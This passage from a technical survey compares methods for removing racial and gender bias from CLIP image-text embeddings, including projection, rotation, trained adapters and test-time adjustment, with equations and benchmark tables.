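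Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, tested this on ViT-B/32 embeddings of FairFace photographs. They trained separate random forests for race, gender and age, and took the 100 most important coordinates from each. The race and gender lists shared 37 coordinates, the age and gender lists 31, and the race and age lists 20. Overwriting the coordinates for race would therefore also damage information about gender and age. They call this severe entanglement, but two random lists of 100 out of 512 would also share about 20 coordinates, so the overlap between race and age is what chance would produce. Even that much overlap is a problem for SFID, which can remove one attribute without damaging the others only if the lists are separate.

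The choice of coordinates also transferred poorly between datasets. Of the 50 coordinates most important for gender in FairFace's portraits, only 24 were also in the top 50 for FACET's full-body photographs. Chance would give an overlap of about five, so the lists are related, but a developer who chose coordinates using portraits would miss about half of the most important ones for full-body photographs.

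In their third test, the researchers edited the embeddings to remove race, then trained a new linear classifier to predict race, gender or age from the edited embeddings. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent. The bottom row gives the accuracy that guessing would achieve if all groups were equally common.

| Edit for race | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 94.7 | 60.2 |
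| SFID, 100 coordinates | 70.9 | 94.5 | 60.2 |
| 1 direction removed | 71.5 | 94.7 | 60.3 |
| 5 directions removed | 27.5 | 94.7 | 59.9 |
| 10 directions removed | 19.1 | 68.3 | 47.5 |
| Guessing | 14.3 | 50.0 | 11.1 |

Overwriting almost a fifth of the coordinates barely made race harder to predict. Removing five directions left little linear information about race but almost all the information about gender and age. Removing ten directions also reduced the information about gender and age.

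The directions come from the researchers' own method, Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD). It trains a linear classifier to predict race, removes the directions that the classifier uses, and trains another classifier on what is left. It repeats this until it has removed the chosen number of directions. If Π is the matrix that extracts the part of an embedding *x* lying along the removed directions, the result is

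$$
x' = x - \Pi x + \Pi \bar{x}
$$

The vector *x̄* is the average embedding of the faces that are hardest for a random forest to classify, as in SFID. Every embedding therefore has the same neutral content along the removed directions. Adding this average back raised classification accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points over removal alone and hardly changed the measured bias.

A new classifier's accuracy shows how much information about race remains, but not how much that information affects a search. For example, SFID cut gender skew by more than half, although gender stayed almost as easy to predict. Zhao and colleagues ran the same gender tests as Jung's team and found that SPD had only a small advantage over SFID. With ViT-B/32, SPD's skew was 0.070, compared with 0.074 for SFID, and its accuracy on FACET's occupations was 0.9 points lower. They did not report skew by race. The experiment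 is good evidence that race is spread across multiple directions, but it doesn't show how much removing them would reduce racial skew in searches.

### Orthogonal projection

Removing directions from an embedding is called orthogonal projection. Put the directions into the columns of a matrix *A*. The part of an embedding *z* that lies along them is the combination *Ax* that comes closest to *z*. At the closest point, the remainder *z* − *Ax* is at right angles to every column of *A*:

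$$
A^{T}(z - Ax) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = (A^{T}A)^{-1}A^{T}z
$$

Subtracting *Ax* from *z* gives the projected embedding, *Pz*, where

$$
P = I - A(A^{T}A)^{-1}A^{T}
$$

Multiplying *P* by *A*ᵀ gives zero, so the projected embedding has no similarity to any of the removed directions. The factor (*A*ᵀ*A*)⁻¹ keeps the formula from subtracting the shared part twice when columns of *A* partly overlap.

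*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) gets its directions from text prompts instead of the labelled photographs that SPD needs. The method embeds prompts such as "A photo of a male." and "A photo of a female.", uses these embeddings as the columns of *A*, and applies *P* to the text embeddings only. It needs no images, labels or training.

Projection alone could make accuracy worse. When a ResNet-50 version of CLIP was tested on telling blond hair from dark hair, projecting out gender lowered accuracy on the worst combination of gender and hair colour from 75.9% to 61.4%. Chuang and colleagues suggest that a few prompts give only a rough estimate of the right directions.

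They therefore correct *P* with pairs of prompts that should mean the same once gender is gone, such as "A photo of a male celebrity with dark hair." and its female counterpart. Write *P*₀ for the original projection and *r* for the difference between the two embeddings in a pair. The team looks for the matrix that stays close to *P*₀ but shrinks these differences, averaged over all the pairs, with *λ* setting how much the second aim counts:

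$$
\min_{P}\ \left(\|P-P_0\|^2 + \lambda\,\operatorname{mean}_{r}\|Pr\|^2\right)
$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

$$
P^{*} = P_0\,(I + C)^{-1}, \qquad C = \lambda\,\operatorname{mean}_{r}\left(r\,r^{T}\right)
$$

For a single pair of prompts with embeddings a distance *δ* apart, the factor (*I* + *C*)⁻¹ shrinks an embedding's component along their difference to 1/(1 + *λδ*²) of its original size. If the two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.9, *δ*² is 0.2. With *λ* at 1,000, the value the team used for classification, only about 0.5% of that component remains. The correction is therefore almost a second projection, one that would remove the difference between two otherwise identical prompts. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 82.2%. The pairs had to include hair colour, since without it accuracy fell to 52.8%, well below the original model's.

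For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the researchers used the correction without *P*₀ because they wanted to balance the groups in the pictures, not erase them. They built pairs of prompts from 80 professions and five groups, such as "a photo of a Latino doctor" and "a photo of an Indian doctor", then tested the correction on 20 other professions. Human annotators labelled the race of the people in the generated pictures. The distance from an even split fell from 0.72 to 0.59. If one group dominated and the other four were equally common, the dominant group's share of the pictures would fall from about 85% to 73%. The correction did little for professions such as mathematician, which CLIP links to historical figures. The full method also reduced racial skew in searches of FairFace, by amounts that varied widely between models.

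### Removing "female" but not "doctor"

Projecting out whole prompts can also remove content that the user needs. Suppose, as a simplification, that the embedding of "a photo of a female doctor" is *d* + *g* and that of "a photo of a male doctor" is *d* − *g*, where *d* represents the doctor and *g* the gender. Their sum is 2*d* and their difference is 2*g*. If both embeddings are columns of the matrix *A*, the span of the columns therefore includes *d* as well as *g*, and the projection removes both. Only minor details of the query "a photo of a doctor" remain, and scaling the embedding back to length 1 magnifies them.

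Lian and colleagues point out this problem and use differences between prompts instead. In the example, their matrix has the single column 2*g*, so *d* remains. They present Chuang and colleagues' projection as a case of the problem, which is only partly fair. In the hair-colour test, the prompts chosen for removal mentioned a man, a woman or a celebrity, but not hair. The projection would have erased what those prompts share, such as the idea of a photograph of a person, but it did not directly target hair colour.

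With *n* groups, the method chooses one group-explicit prompt as a reference and subtracts its embedding from each of the others:

$$
a_i = p_i - p_1, \qquad i = 2,\dots,n
$$

With one prompt for each of FairFace's seven racial labels, subtracting the White prompt's embedding from each of the others gives six differences. The difference between any other two groups follows from these. For example, Black minus Indian equals (Black minus White) minus (Indian minus White). The attribute subspace therefore has at most six dimensions, out of the 768 in ViT-L/14, and fewer if one difference is a combination of the others. An embedding at right angles to all six differences has the same similarity to all seven prompts, but that similarity needn't be zero, so the embedding can keep what the prompts have in common.

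The researchers use several wordings for each group to reduce the influence of any one. GPT-5 rewrites the query for each group ("a photo of a male doctor") and supplies variants ("a photo of a man doctor", "a photo of a doctor who is a male person"). The average of their embeddings, scaled to length 1, is the group's *p*. The researchers edit both image and text embeddings. In their tests, editing only one of the two removed less bias.

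Race presents a difficulty that these tests of gender, age and skin tone don't cover. Earlier studies found that the word "White" adds little to a prompt about a person, so "a photo of a White doctor" may match photographs of White doctors poorly. A query equally similar to all seven prompts could therefore still favour one group's photographs.

### Choosing how much to remove

Full projection removes everything along the attribute directions, including content that a user may want. Lian and colleagues calculate a compromise by splitting an embedding *e* of length 1 into a part inside the attribute subspace and a remainder at right angles to it. For example, the attribute part could have length 0.6 and the remainder 0.8, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The debiased embedding *u* keeps the direction of each part but changes the attribute part's length to *α* and the remainder's to √(1 − *α*²), so the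 length of *u* is still 1.

The leakage is *α*, the length of the attribute part that remains. The utility loss is 1 minus the cosine between *u* and *e*:

$$
L(\alpha) = \alpha, \qquad V(\alpha) = 1 - 0.6\,\alpha - 0.8\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}
$$

An *α* of 0.6 leaves the embedding unchanged, with a leakage of 0.6 and no loss. An *α* of 0 gives full projection, with no leakage and a loss of 0.20. As *α* falls between these values, leakage falls and the loss rises.

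The method doesn't assume that it knows how much a developer cares about each of the two. It picks the *α* for which the worse of them is as small as possible. Lian and colleagues first divide each by its highest value, here 0.6 and 0.20, so that both run from 0 to 1. Since one rises while the other falls, the best point is where they are equal:

$$
\frac{\alpha}{0.6} = \frac{1 - 0.6\,\alpha - 0.8\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}}{0.2}
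$$

Multiplying both sides by 0.2 and rearranging gives 0.8√(1 − *α*²) = 1 − *Eα*, where *E* = 0.6 + 0.2/0.6 ≈ 0.933. Squaring both sides turns this into a quadratic equation. Its smaller root is the one that lies in the allowed range:

$$
\alpha^{*} = \frac{E - 0.8\sqrt{E^2-0.36}}{E^2+0.64} \approx 0.24
$$

The utility loss at this point is 0.2 × 0.24/0.6, or about 0.08. The compromise therefore removes 60% of the attribute part with 40% of the utility loss that full projection would cause.

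The answer depends on the decision to rescale leakage and loss. Compared directly, the two would have been equal at about 0.13, which is a much stronger edit. Neither version is right for every purpose, and a developer who wants to stop a search engine from linking a group with crime may well prefer full removal.

The paper also proves a limit on how much the cosine between an image and a text can change, and presents this as a guarantee of usefulness. But the limit is loose, allowing a change of up to 0.8 if the image and the text both have an attribute part of 0.6. Even with attribute parts of 0.1, it allows a change of about 0.12, which is enough to change many labels. Recall@5 on Flickr30K fell by only 0.6 points in the team's own tests, which is better evidence of usefulness.

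### Rotating the embedding instead of cutting it

Removing one bias can make another one larger. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *WRING Out the Bias*, trace this to the change in length. After projection, the embedding *v* is shorter, and cosine similarity in effect stretches it back to length 1. If *Πv* is the part that the projection removed, everything that remains grows by the factor

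$$
\frac{\|v\|}{\|v - \Pi v\|}
$$

If the removed part of a text embedding has length 0.6 and the remainder has length 0.8, rescaling the remainder to length 1 multiplies it by 1/0.8 = 1.25. Suppose the embedding's cosine is 0.020 higher with one racial group's photographs than with another's, and a developer removes the gender direction. The racial gap grows to 0.025 if the race and gender directions are at right angles, but it may grow or shrink if they overlap. In the study's face datasets, the two directions were nearly at right angles, with average cosines of at most about 0.03.

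Their method, Weighted Rotational Debiasing (WRING), turns the embedding and keeps its length:

$$
v' = v - \Pi v + \|\Pi v\|\,w
$$

The vector *w* has length 1, lies in the subspace of the group embeddings, and has the same cosine with every group. In the example, the part of length 0.6 that pointed more towards one gender now points equally towards both. The remainder, of length 0.8, doesn't change, so any bias at right angles to gender stays.

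The team tested this by removing one attribute and measuring the other. They searched FairFace and the celebrity dataset CelebA for words about appearance ("elegant"), behaviour ("aggressive") and media portrayal ("exotic"), most of them from the So-B-IT list. For each attribute, they recorded the largest gap between any group's share of the top results and its share of the dataset. The table shows the FairFace results, in percentage points, of removing race from ViT-L/14 using average photographs of each group as directions.

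| Method | Race gap, appearance | Behaviour | Media | Change in gender gap, appearance | Behaviour | Media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 | – | – | – |
| SFID | 5.3 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Projection | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| WRING | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Projection and WRING both removed more than half of the racial gap, while SFID removed little or none. Projection also changed the gender gap, by almost half of its original 5.3 points for behaviour words, while WRING barely changed it. These figures don't show whether the gender gap grew or shrank, but in a separate analysis, projection increased the bias it was not set to remove by an average of 27% in ViT-L/14 and 21% in ViT-B/32. WRING changed that bias by less than 2% on average. In an OpenCLIP model, projection increased it by only 5% on average, and the results varied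 widely. The CelebA results on race are less reliable, because CLIP itself assigned the labels "white" and "black".

Directions taken from text barely worked with either method. With them, the average bias in the targeted attribute fell from 0.167 to about 0.15 in ViT-L/14 and rose in the other two models. Directions taken from photographs brought it below 0.05 in all three. The poor results with text are a serious problem for methods that rely on prompts alone.

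The stretching factor can't fully explain the search results. For a single query, it multiplies every picture's score by the same number, so it doesn't change their order. (It can matter in classification, where each label has its own factor.) The photographic directions were average embeddings of whole groups, so they contained everything the groups have in common, much like the prompts that contain "doctor". Projection removed this shared content from the query, which changed the order of the results. WRING's vector *w* points along the same shared content.

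Projecting out only the differences between the group averages would also keep the shared content. It would leave the amount of shared content in the query unchanged, while WRING increases that amount to make up for the length it removes. Gerych and colleagues did not report a comparison of WRING with this projection for photographic directions, so WRING's advantage over projection may come largely from keeping the shared content and not from the rotation.

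WRING gave a less favourable result for race in a test on classifying hair colour in CelebA. Removing gender with WRING cut the accuracy gap for gender from 17.0 to 9.2 points, while projection cut it to 11.9. But the untargeted gap for skin tone grew from 5.3 to 8.9 points with WRING and only to 6.4 with projection. WRING's rotation prevented side effects better in searches than in this classification task.

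### A separate adjustment for each query

*BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calculates new directions for each query instead of using a fixed set, because race or gender may not affect all queries in the same way. For example, the difference between the embeddings of "a male nurse" and "a female nurse" may not point the same way as the difference between those of "a baby boy" and "a baby girl".

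For the query "a photo of a nurse", a small language model writes one version for each group. The system subtracts the original query's embedding from that of each version to get a set of directions, adds directions from a few general prompts such as "a picture of a man" to make the estimate more stable, and removes all of these directions from the query's embedding. This is only the first step, because even without these text directions, the query can still be closer to one group's photographs. In the paper's illustration, the gap between men and women for "doctor" falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

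The second step uses a reference collection of photographs with labels for the attribute. For each group, the system takes the photographs most similar to the partly corrected query *z*′ and averages their embeddings. If the two averages are *μ*₁ and *μ*₂, it looks for the closest embedding to *z*′ that is equally similar to both. The published formula simplifies to

$$
z^{*} \propto z' - \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)\cdot z'}{\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2}\,(\mu_1-\mu_2)
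$$

This is another orthogonal projection, along the difference between the average embeddings of the two groups' photographs. It reduces the gap in the illustration to zero. For more than two groups, Gerych and colleagues use a numerical solver, but the same reasoning applies. With seven racial groups, the query must be at right angles to six differences between averages.

The second step suits race better than prompts do, because it doesn't depend on how well CLIP understands the word "White". Its weak point is that it needs a reference collection with race labels. The researchers suggest that a developer without labels could get them from a classifier, even CLIP itself. But CLIP often fails to label White faces as White, so a "White" average built from its labels would leave out many White people, and the correction would equalise the wrong groups.

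Equal averages also don't guarantee equal shares of the search results, because a group whose photographs vary more in their similarity to a query can have more photographs among the top results. Using only the reference photographs most similar to the query reduces this problem if the searched collection resembles the reference collection.

The method must detect queries that specify race, such as "a Black doctor", and skip the correction, because they depend on the racial information in the embedding. It also needs a language model to rewrite each new query, which adds cost and delay.

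The later WRING paper replaced the projection in this kind of query-specific pipeline with rotation. On FairFace, rotation again changed the untargeted attribute less than projection did, while still reducing the targeted bias. A developer can therefore choose the directions separately from the operation that removes them. In these experiments, whether the targeted bias fell at all depended on having good directions, which came from labelled photographs.

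## Debiasing by training a small added part

Projection removes directions that a developer has already found. Another group of methods lets training find the correction. The developer freezes both of CLIP's encoders, adds a small component before or after one of them, and trains only that component to minimise a loss with two parts:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{bias}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}
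$$

The first part of the loss falls as race or gender becomes harder to detect. The second part, weighted by λ, is lower when the treated model stays close to the original or keeps matching images with their captions. Without it, training could minimize the loss by giving every image the same score for every text.

### Extra tokens and an adversary

CLIP's text encoder splits a query into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each. Prompt Array, the method of Berg and colleagues, adds two trained vectors in front of these. The two vectors don't correspond to actual words, and they are the same for every query. The method doesn't change image embeddings, so a search engine can keep the ones it has stored.

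The bias loss comes from an adversary, a second network that learns to detect whatever the added component should hide. Here it is a small classifier. It receives the similarity scores between one photograph and ten queries, such as "a photo of a smart person" and "a photo of a criminal person", and predicts the person's gender from those ten numbers alone. Training alternates between the adversary and the two vectors, whose loss is

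$$
\mathcal{L} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}
$$

The first term trains the vectors to raise the adversary's error. The second is CLIP's contrastive loss, calculated on captioned photographs from Flickr30K. The gender labels come from FairFace.

With ViT-B/16, gender MaxSkew in the top 1,000 results fell from 0.233 to 0.113, while Recall@5 on Flickr30K rose from 85.9% to 88.5%. Recall rose because of the extra training on Flickr photographs. The same training without the adversary raised it to 90.6%, so debiasing reduced the gain by about two points.

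Berg and colleagues trained on gender labels, not race labels, but MaxSkew for race still fell by 40%, from 0.549 to about 0.33. This goes against Hamidieh and colleagues' conclusion that debiasing for gender can make racial bias worse, and unlike their audit, it compares the same model before and after debiasing. However, the 69% reduction in gender skew in this test matches that of the version trained without the contrastive loss, whose Recall@5 dropped to 64.2%, so the test may have used that version. Damaged text embeddings make search results more random, which lowers the skew for any attribute, so some of the improvement on race may be a side effect of that damage.

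The team also repeated OpenAI's test with crime and animal labels. The table gives the percentage of FairFace faces that received a crime label.

| | White | Middle Eastern | Latino | Black | Indian | Southeast Asian | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 26.9 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After | 14.9 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Every group's rate fell, but the method did not reduce the ratio between groups, and White faces still received a crime label about nine times as often as Black faces. "Criminal" was one of the ten training words, so the result may not extend to insults that the training left out.

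Training the text encoder itself, instead of two added vectors, can make bias worse. When the researchers trained the encoder's last layers against the adversary, with no contrastive loss, gender MaxSkew rose to 0.691. That is almost the maximum for two groups, so nearly every result showed the same gender.

### A correction to the image embedding

*DeAR* (Seth, Hemani and Agarwal, 2023) describes a problem that might explain this failure. If a component is trained only to make a classifier wrong, it can succeed by swapping the classifier's answers. The classifier then labels every man a woman and every woman a man, but the embeddings still separate the two groups perfectly. *DeAR* therefore also penalises the classifier's confidence.

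The method has two stages. The team first trained a classifier to predict race, gender and age from CLIP's embeddings of FairFace's 86,700 training photographs. They then froze the classifier and trained a single linear layer *R*, whose output they add to the image embedding *v*:

$$
v' = v + Rv, \qquad
\mathcal{L} = \|v-v'\| + \sum_{a}\left(\max_c p_a(c) - 10^{-4}\,\mathrm{CE}_a\right)
$$

The sum runs over race, gender and age. For each attribute, *p*ₐ(*c*) is the probability that the classifier gives to class *c*, and CEₐ is its error on the true label. The first term keeps the new embedding close to the old one. The second pushes the classifier towards equal probabilities for all classes (one-seventh each for race), and the third rewards wrong answers.

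A linear layer can reproduce orthogonal projection exactly by learning *R* = −Π. Training can also find a smaller change that preserves more of the embedding. But this training hides race from only one frozen classifier, and a new classifier trained on the altered embeddings might still detect it. Zhao and colleagues tested SFID this way and found race almost as easy to predict as before. To show that DeAR removes the information, Seth and colleagues use a weaker test, two-dimensional plots in which the groups overlap more. They also tried training the classifier and the layer together, but training didn't converge.

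The same paper introduced PATA, because nothing in a cropped face makes one caption fit better than another. For each scene, Seth and colleagues wrote captions that should fit equally well whatever the person's race. The captions include "software professional" and "homeless person" for people on benches, and "genius" and "bio-terrorist" for people in laboratories. The table shows CLIP's MaxSkew for race.

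| Test | Captions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, top 1,000 | Positive | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| FairFace, top 1,000 | Negative | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| PATA, top 100 | Positive | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| PATA, top 100 | Negative | 0.69 | 0.64 |

For negative captions on FairFace, DeAR reduced the most over-represented race from about 2.3 times its reference share to 1.9 times. However, the most under-represented race became even more under-represented, with the average MinSkew falling from −5.1 to −6.3. A group with a single picture in the top 1,000 would score about −5, so for some captions at least one group must have had no pictures in the top 1,000. In FLAVA, another image-text model, DeAR raised the racial MaxSkew in three of the four tests.

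DeAR lowered ViT-B/32's accuracy on ImageNet from 58.1% to 55.8%. On CIFAR-100, a test with 100 everyday categories, the error rate for the category "man" rose from 45% to 71%. Seth and colleagues consider this a sign of success, because the method is meant to hide gender. But it would worsen the results for someone searching for "man", and removing race could do the same to a search for "a Black doctor".

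### Measuring dependence instead of training a classifier

Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024), in *FairerCLIP*, avoid the classifier altogether. They measure how strongly a treated embedding *Z* depends on an attribute *S*, such as race, with a formula:

$$
\mathrm{Dep}(Z,S) = \sum_j \sum_{\beta} \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(Z_j,\beta(S)\right)^2
$$

Here *Z*ⱼ is one of the numbers in the embedding, and β ranges over functions of the attribute. For race, a simple β equals 1 for Black faces and 0 for all others. Its covariance with *Z*ⱼ is zero if Black faces have the same average *Z*ⱼ as everyone else. The whole score is zero if every group has the same average embedding.

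The paper treats a score of zero as full independence from race, but the formula compares only averages. As with BendVLM, equal averages don't guarantee equal shares of the search results.

FairerCLIP trains two maps, one for image embeddings and one for text embeddings. Each number that a map produces is a weighted sum of the input's closeness to the training examples *x*ᵢ:

$$
z_j = \sum_i \theta_{ji}\,k(x_i,x)
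$$

The kernel *k* is a bell-shaped function that equals 1 when *x* and *x*ᵢ coincide and shrinks as they move apart. This allows the map to follow curved patterns that a linear layer would miss. Training chooses the weights θ to maximise

$$
\mathrm{Dep}(Z_I,Y)+\mathrm{Dep}(Z_T,Y)-\tau_I\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z_I,S)-\tau_T\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z_T,S)+\tau_z\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z_I,Z_T)
$$

*Z*_I and *Z*_T are the treated image and text embeddings, and *Y* is whatever the system should predict, such as hair colour. The first two terms preserve information about *Y*, the next two remove the attribute, and the last keeps images and texts matched. With one map held fixed, standard linear algebra gives the best version of the other directly, so the method updates the two maps in turn. Training on CelebA took 222 seconds, compared with 1,878 to 20,602 seconds for five alternatives.

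When labels are missing, FairerCLIP uses CLIP's own predictions. It updates the predictions of *Y* after each round of training but keeps the first predictions of the attribute *S*, because *S* becomes harder to predict as training removes it. These first predictions are less reliable for race, since CLIP often fails to label White faces as White.

Even so, the reported reductions are large. In searches of FairFace with ten prompts, such as "A photo of a criminal person", racial MaxSkew fell from 0.743 to 0.408 in ViT-B/32 and from 0.768 to 0.428 in ViT-L/14. In both models, the most over-represented race went from just over twice its reference share to about 1.5 times. But the maps are specific to the labels in *Y*, so a developer would have to train new ones for a different task. A general search engine has no fixed list of labels to train on because its users can type anything.

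### Changing neutral prompts only

*SANER* (Hirota, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds the output of a small two-layer network to the text embedding. The network is trained to balance prompts that don't mention race, such as "a doctor", and to leave alone those that do, such as "a Black doctor".

Training starts from an ordinary caption, such as "A woman is eating salad." A program replaces the gendered word to make a neutral version, "A person is eating salad," and also writes one explicit version for each group. If *h* is the treated embedding of the neutral version and *e*_g is CLIP's original embedding of the version for group *g*, the bias loss for *n* groups is the standard deviation of their similarities:

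$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{bias}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_g (s_g-\bar{s})^2}, \qquad s_g=\cos(h,e_g)
$$

This loss is zero when the neutral caption is equally similar to every explicit one. Two further losses use the original caption, "A woman is eating salad." One keeps the caption's embedding close to its original value, and the other keeps the embedding matched with the caption's photograph. The network thus learns to move captions that name no group and to leave the others in place.

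This method requires lists of words about gender, age and race, but no labels for the people in the photographs. Hirota and colleagues could therefore train on 170,624 captioned pictures from COCO instead of a collection of faces. The table shows racial MaxSkew in the top 1,000 FairFace results for ViT-B/16, with Chuang and colleagues' projection for comparison.

| Queries about | Original | Projection | SANER |
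|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.622 | 0.569 | 0.493 |
| Occupations | 0.574 | 0.753 | 0.457 |
| Activities | 0.683 | 0.670 | 0.466 |

SANER reduced the racial scores by 20% to 32%, compared with 57% to 61% for gender. A likely reason is that the loss compares texts only with other texts, so a balanced query can still lie closer to one group's photographs, as with Lian and colleagues' projection. ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, from 65.4% to 65.2%.

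To test whether debiasing preserved explicitly requested genders, the team put the debiased text encoder into Stable Diffusion 2.1 and used prompts such as "A photo of a female doctor". With SANER, every picture showed the requested gender, as with the original encoder. With projection, only 58% of pictures for "female" prompts and 79% for "male" prompts did. For prompts that didn't specify a gender, SANER reduced the average share of the more common gender from about 86% to 78%.

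Hirota and colleagues ran that check only for gender, and the results for race may be worse. The network learns to preserve explicit wording from the original captions, and everyday captions probably say "woman" far more often than "Black woman". The program's racial versions of the captions serve only as fixed points of comparison, so they don't teach the network to leave prompts that name a race unchanged.

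### Which encoder to treat

Prompt Array and SANER alter the text side, DeAR alters the image side, and FairerCLIP alters both. Seth and colleagues chose images for DeAR because suitable training data is easier to find. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli argue in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) that debiasing only one side damages the match between images and texts, because each encoder has its own biases.

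They tested each encoder separately for six kinds of bias, using association tests. The image encoder significantly linked men with careers and women with family. The text encoder had significant biases on race and on gender and science. Contrary to the usual stereotype, it placed men closer to the liberal arts, while the image encoder had a small, insignificant bias towards linking men with science. A method such as CLIP-clip, which deletes the same coordinates from both image and text embeddings, relies on the two encoders being biased in the same way.

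*Freeze and Reveal* (2025) found more of CLIP's gender bias in the image encoder than in the text encoder. This agrees with the career result but not with the science result, and the location of racial bias can't be inferred from a finding about gender. Association tests on CLIP are also unstable. In MMBias, both encoders had strong biases about religion and nationality, so the location of a bias seems to depend on the group and the test.

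For a search engine, the location matters less than one might expect. If *P* is an orthogonal projection, *v* an image embedding and *e* a text embedding, then

$$
(Pv)\cdot e = v\cdot(Pe)
$$

Projecting either the image or the text vector gives the same dot product, and the cosines differ only because CLIP rescales the projected vector to length 1. The choice matters more for systems that reuse only one of CLIP's encoders, because correcting the other encoder doesn't affect them. Stable Diffusion, for example, uses the text encoder, while some chat models use the image encoder.

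Zhang and colleagues treat both sides with one small module *b*, which estimates the biased part of an embedding so that the system can subtract it:

$$
v' = v - b(v), \qquad e' = e - b(e)
$$

An alignment loss makes the part subtracted from an image correspond to the part subtracted from its text. For a photograph of an Indian person and the text "a photo of an Indian person", the loss compares the part removed from the text with a long list of recent texts, and the part removed from the photograph with the matching list of recent photographs. The loss is low if both parts resemble the same entries on their lists, such as those for other Indian people.

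A counterfactual loss then trains the module on the original text half the time and on a version that names another group the other half. Either way, the treated text should match the recent photographs in the same way the original text did. The table shows what each loss contributes when the team removes race from ViT-B/16. MaxSkew is measured on FairFace, and Recall@5 is measured on finding Flickr images from their captions.

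| Version | Racial MaxSkew | ImageNet accuracy | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.528 | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| Full method | 0.353 | 68.1% | 83.8% |
| No alignment loss | 0.492 | 67.8% | 84.1% |
| No counterfactual loss | 0.540 | 68.3% | 85.3% |

The alignment loss greatly improves the removal of racial bias but does little to preserve the match between images and texts. Recall@5 is slightly lower with the loss than without it. The experiment therefore supports debiasing images and texts together, but not the explanation that mismatched biases make debiased models less useful.

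When the module removed gender, age and race bias at once, the benefit for race was much smaller, with a racial MaxSkew of about 0.47, judging by the paper's combined score for accuracy and fairness. The counterfactual loss is also designed to give "a Black person" and "an Asian person" nearly the same embedding, so a search engine would have to switch the module off for queries that name a group.

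### Adapting to each query

*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides for each query whether to correct for bias. It adds no permanent component. When a query arrives, the system spends a few steps training the encoder that handles it, produces the results, and then restores the original weights. The encoder for the other kind of input stays frozen.

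The gate is a test on the best match. For a text query *q*, the system finds the most similar picture *y*\* and compares its score with the average score that the same picture gets from a set *A* of group prompts, such as "a photo of a Black person":

$$
\delta = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \cos(q,y^{*}) - \operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(a,y^{*}) < 0.02
$$

Otherwise δ is 0. As an invented example, suppose the best match for "a photo of a kind person" scores 0.25 with the query and 0.24 on average with the group prompts. The difference is 0.01, so the gate opens. A picture of a teapot might score 0.30 with "a photo of a teapot" and 0.15 on average with the group prompts. The difference is 0.15, so the gate stays closed.

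In practice, the gate separates queries about people from queries about objects. It opened for 99.9% of queries on UTKFace and 0.1% on ImageNet. It doesn't measure whether the results are biased, so it would open for a query about people even if the results were already balanced. It can fail to open when objects or scenery dominate the best match, and it can open by mistake for a cake topped with human figurines.

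The training steps use a reward. Each candidate picture *k* gets

$$
r_k = (s_k-\bar{s}) - \delta\,\lambda\sum_c \alpha_{kc}\left(p_c-\frac{1}{C}\right)
$$

The first part of the reward is high if the picture matches the query better than the average candidate does, according to a fixed ViT-L/14. The second part, which applies only when the gate is open, uses average embeddings of labelled photographs to estimate how strongly the picture belongs to each of *C* groups (α) and what share of the candidates each group makes up (*p*). If one of two groups makes up 70% of the candidates, a picture that clearly belongs to it has a sum of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and loses reward, while a picture that clearly belongs to the other group has a sum of −0.2 and gains reward. Training then adjusts the encoder so that high-reward pictures become more similar to the query.

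The table gives MaxSkew for race when the photographs that define the groups come from the training part of the same dataset.

| Dataset | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | ViT-B/16 | 0.528 | 0.372 |
| FairFace | ViT-B/32 | 0.568 | 0.389 |
| UTKFace | ViT-B/16 | 0.575 | 0.150 |
| UTKFace | ViT-B/32 | 0.698 | 0.351 |

The reductions are substantial, but the method trains on almost the same quantity that the test measures. With the gate open, it balances the groups in the top 1,024 candidates for a query, and the test then measures their balance in the top 1,000. Balancing gender and race together on UTKFace left a racial MaxSkew of 0.381 in ViT-B/16, well above the 0.150 from balancing race alone.

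ViT-B/16's ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.3% to about 70.4%, mainly because the reward comes from a larger and more accurate model. With a reward model of the same size, accuracy reached only 68.7% in the gender experiment. The gate does protect accuracy, which was 54.0% when Han and colleagues applied the balancing reward to every query.

Queries that name a group also open the gate, because they closely resemble a group prompt. For queries that specified a gender, the share of the top ten results showing that gender fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. With the balancing reward alone it fell to 53.2%, so the matching reward prevents most of the loss. Han and colleagues did not repeat this test for race. The procedure also increases the time per query from 4.5 milliseconds with ordinary CLIP to 111 with the gate closed and 467 with it open.

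## Debiasing by finding the internal parts that carry the association

Projection and trained corrections change CLIP's embeddings without identifying which part of the network produced the bias. Some newer methods try to find the source, either among attention heads, which are parts of the encoder, or among features that a second network extracts from the embedding. If one such part linked faces with crime, a developer could edit it, leave the rest alone and explain what the edit did. Of the four methods below, only SEM and DebiasLens have results for race. The other two have results for gender, and one of them also has results for misleading backgrounds.

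### Splitting an embedding by attention head

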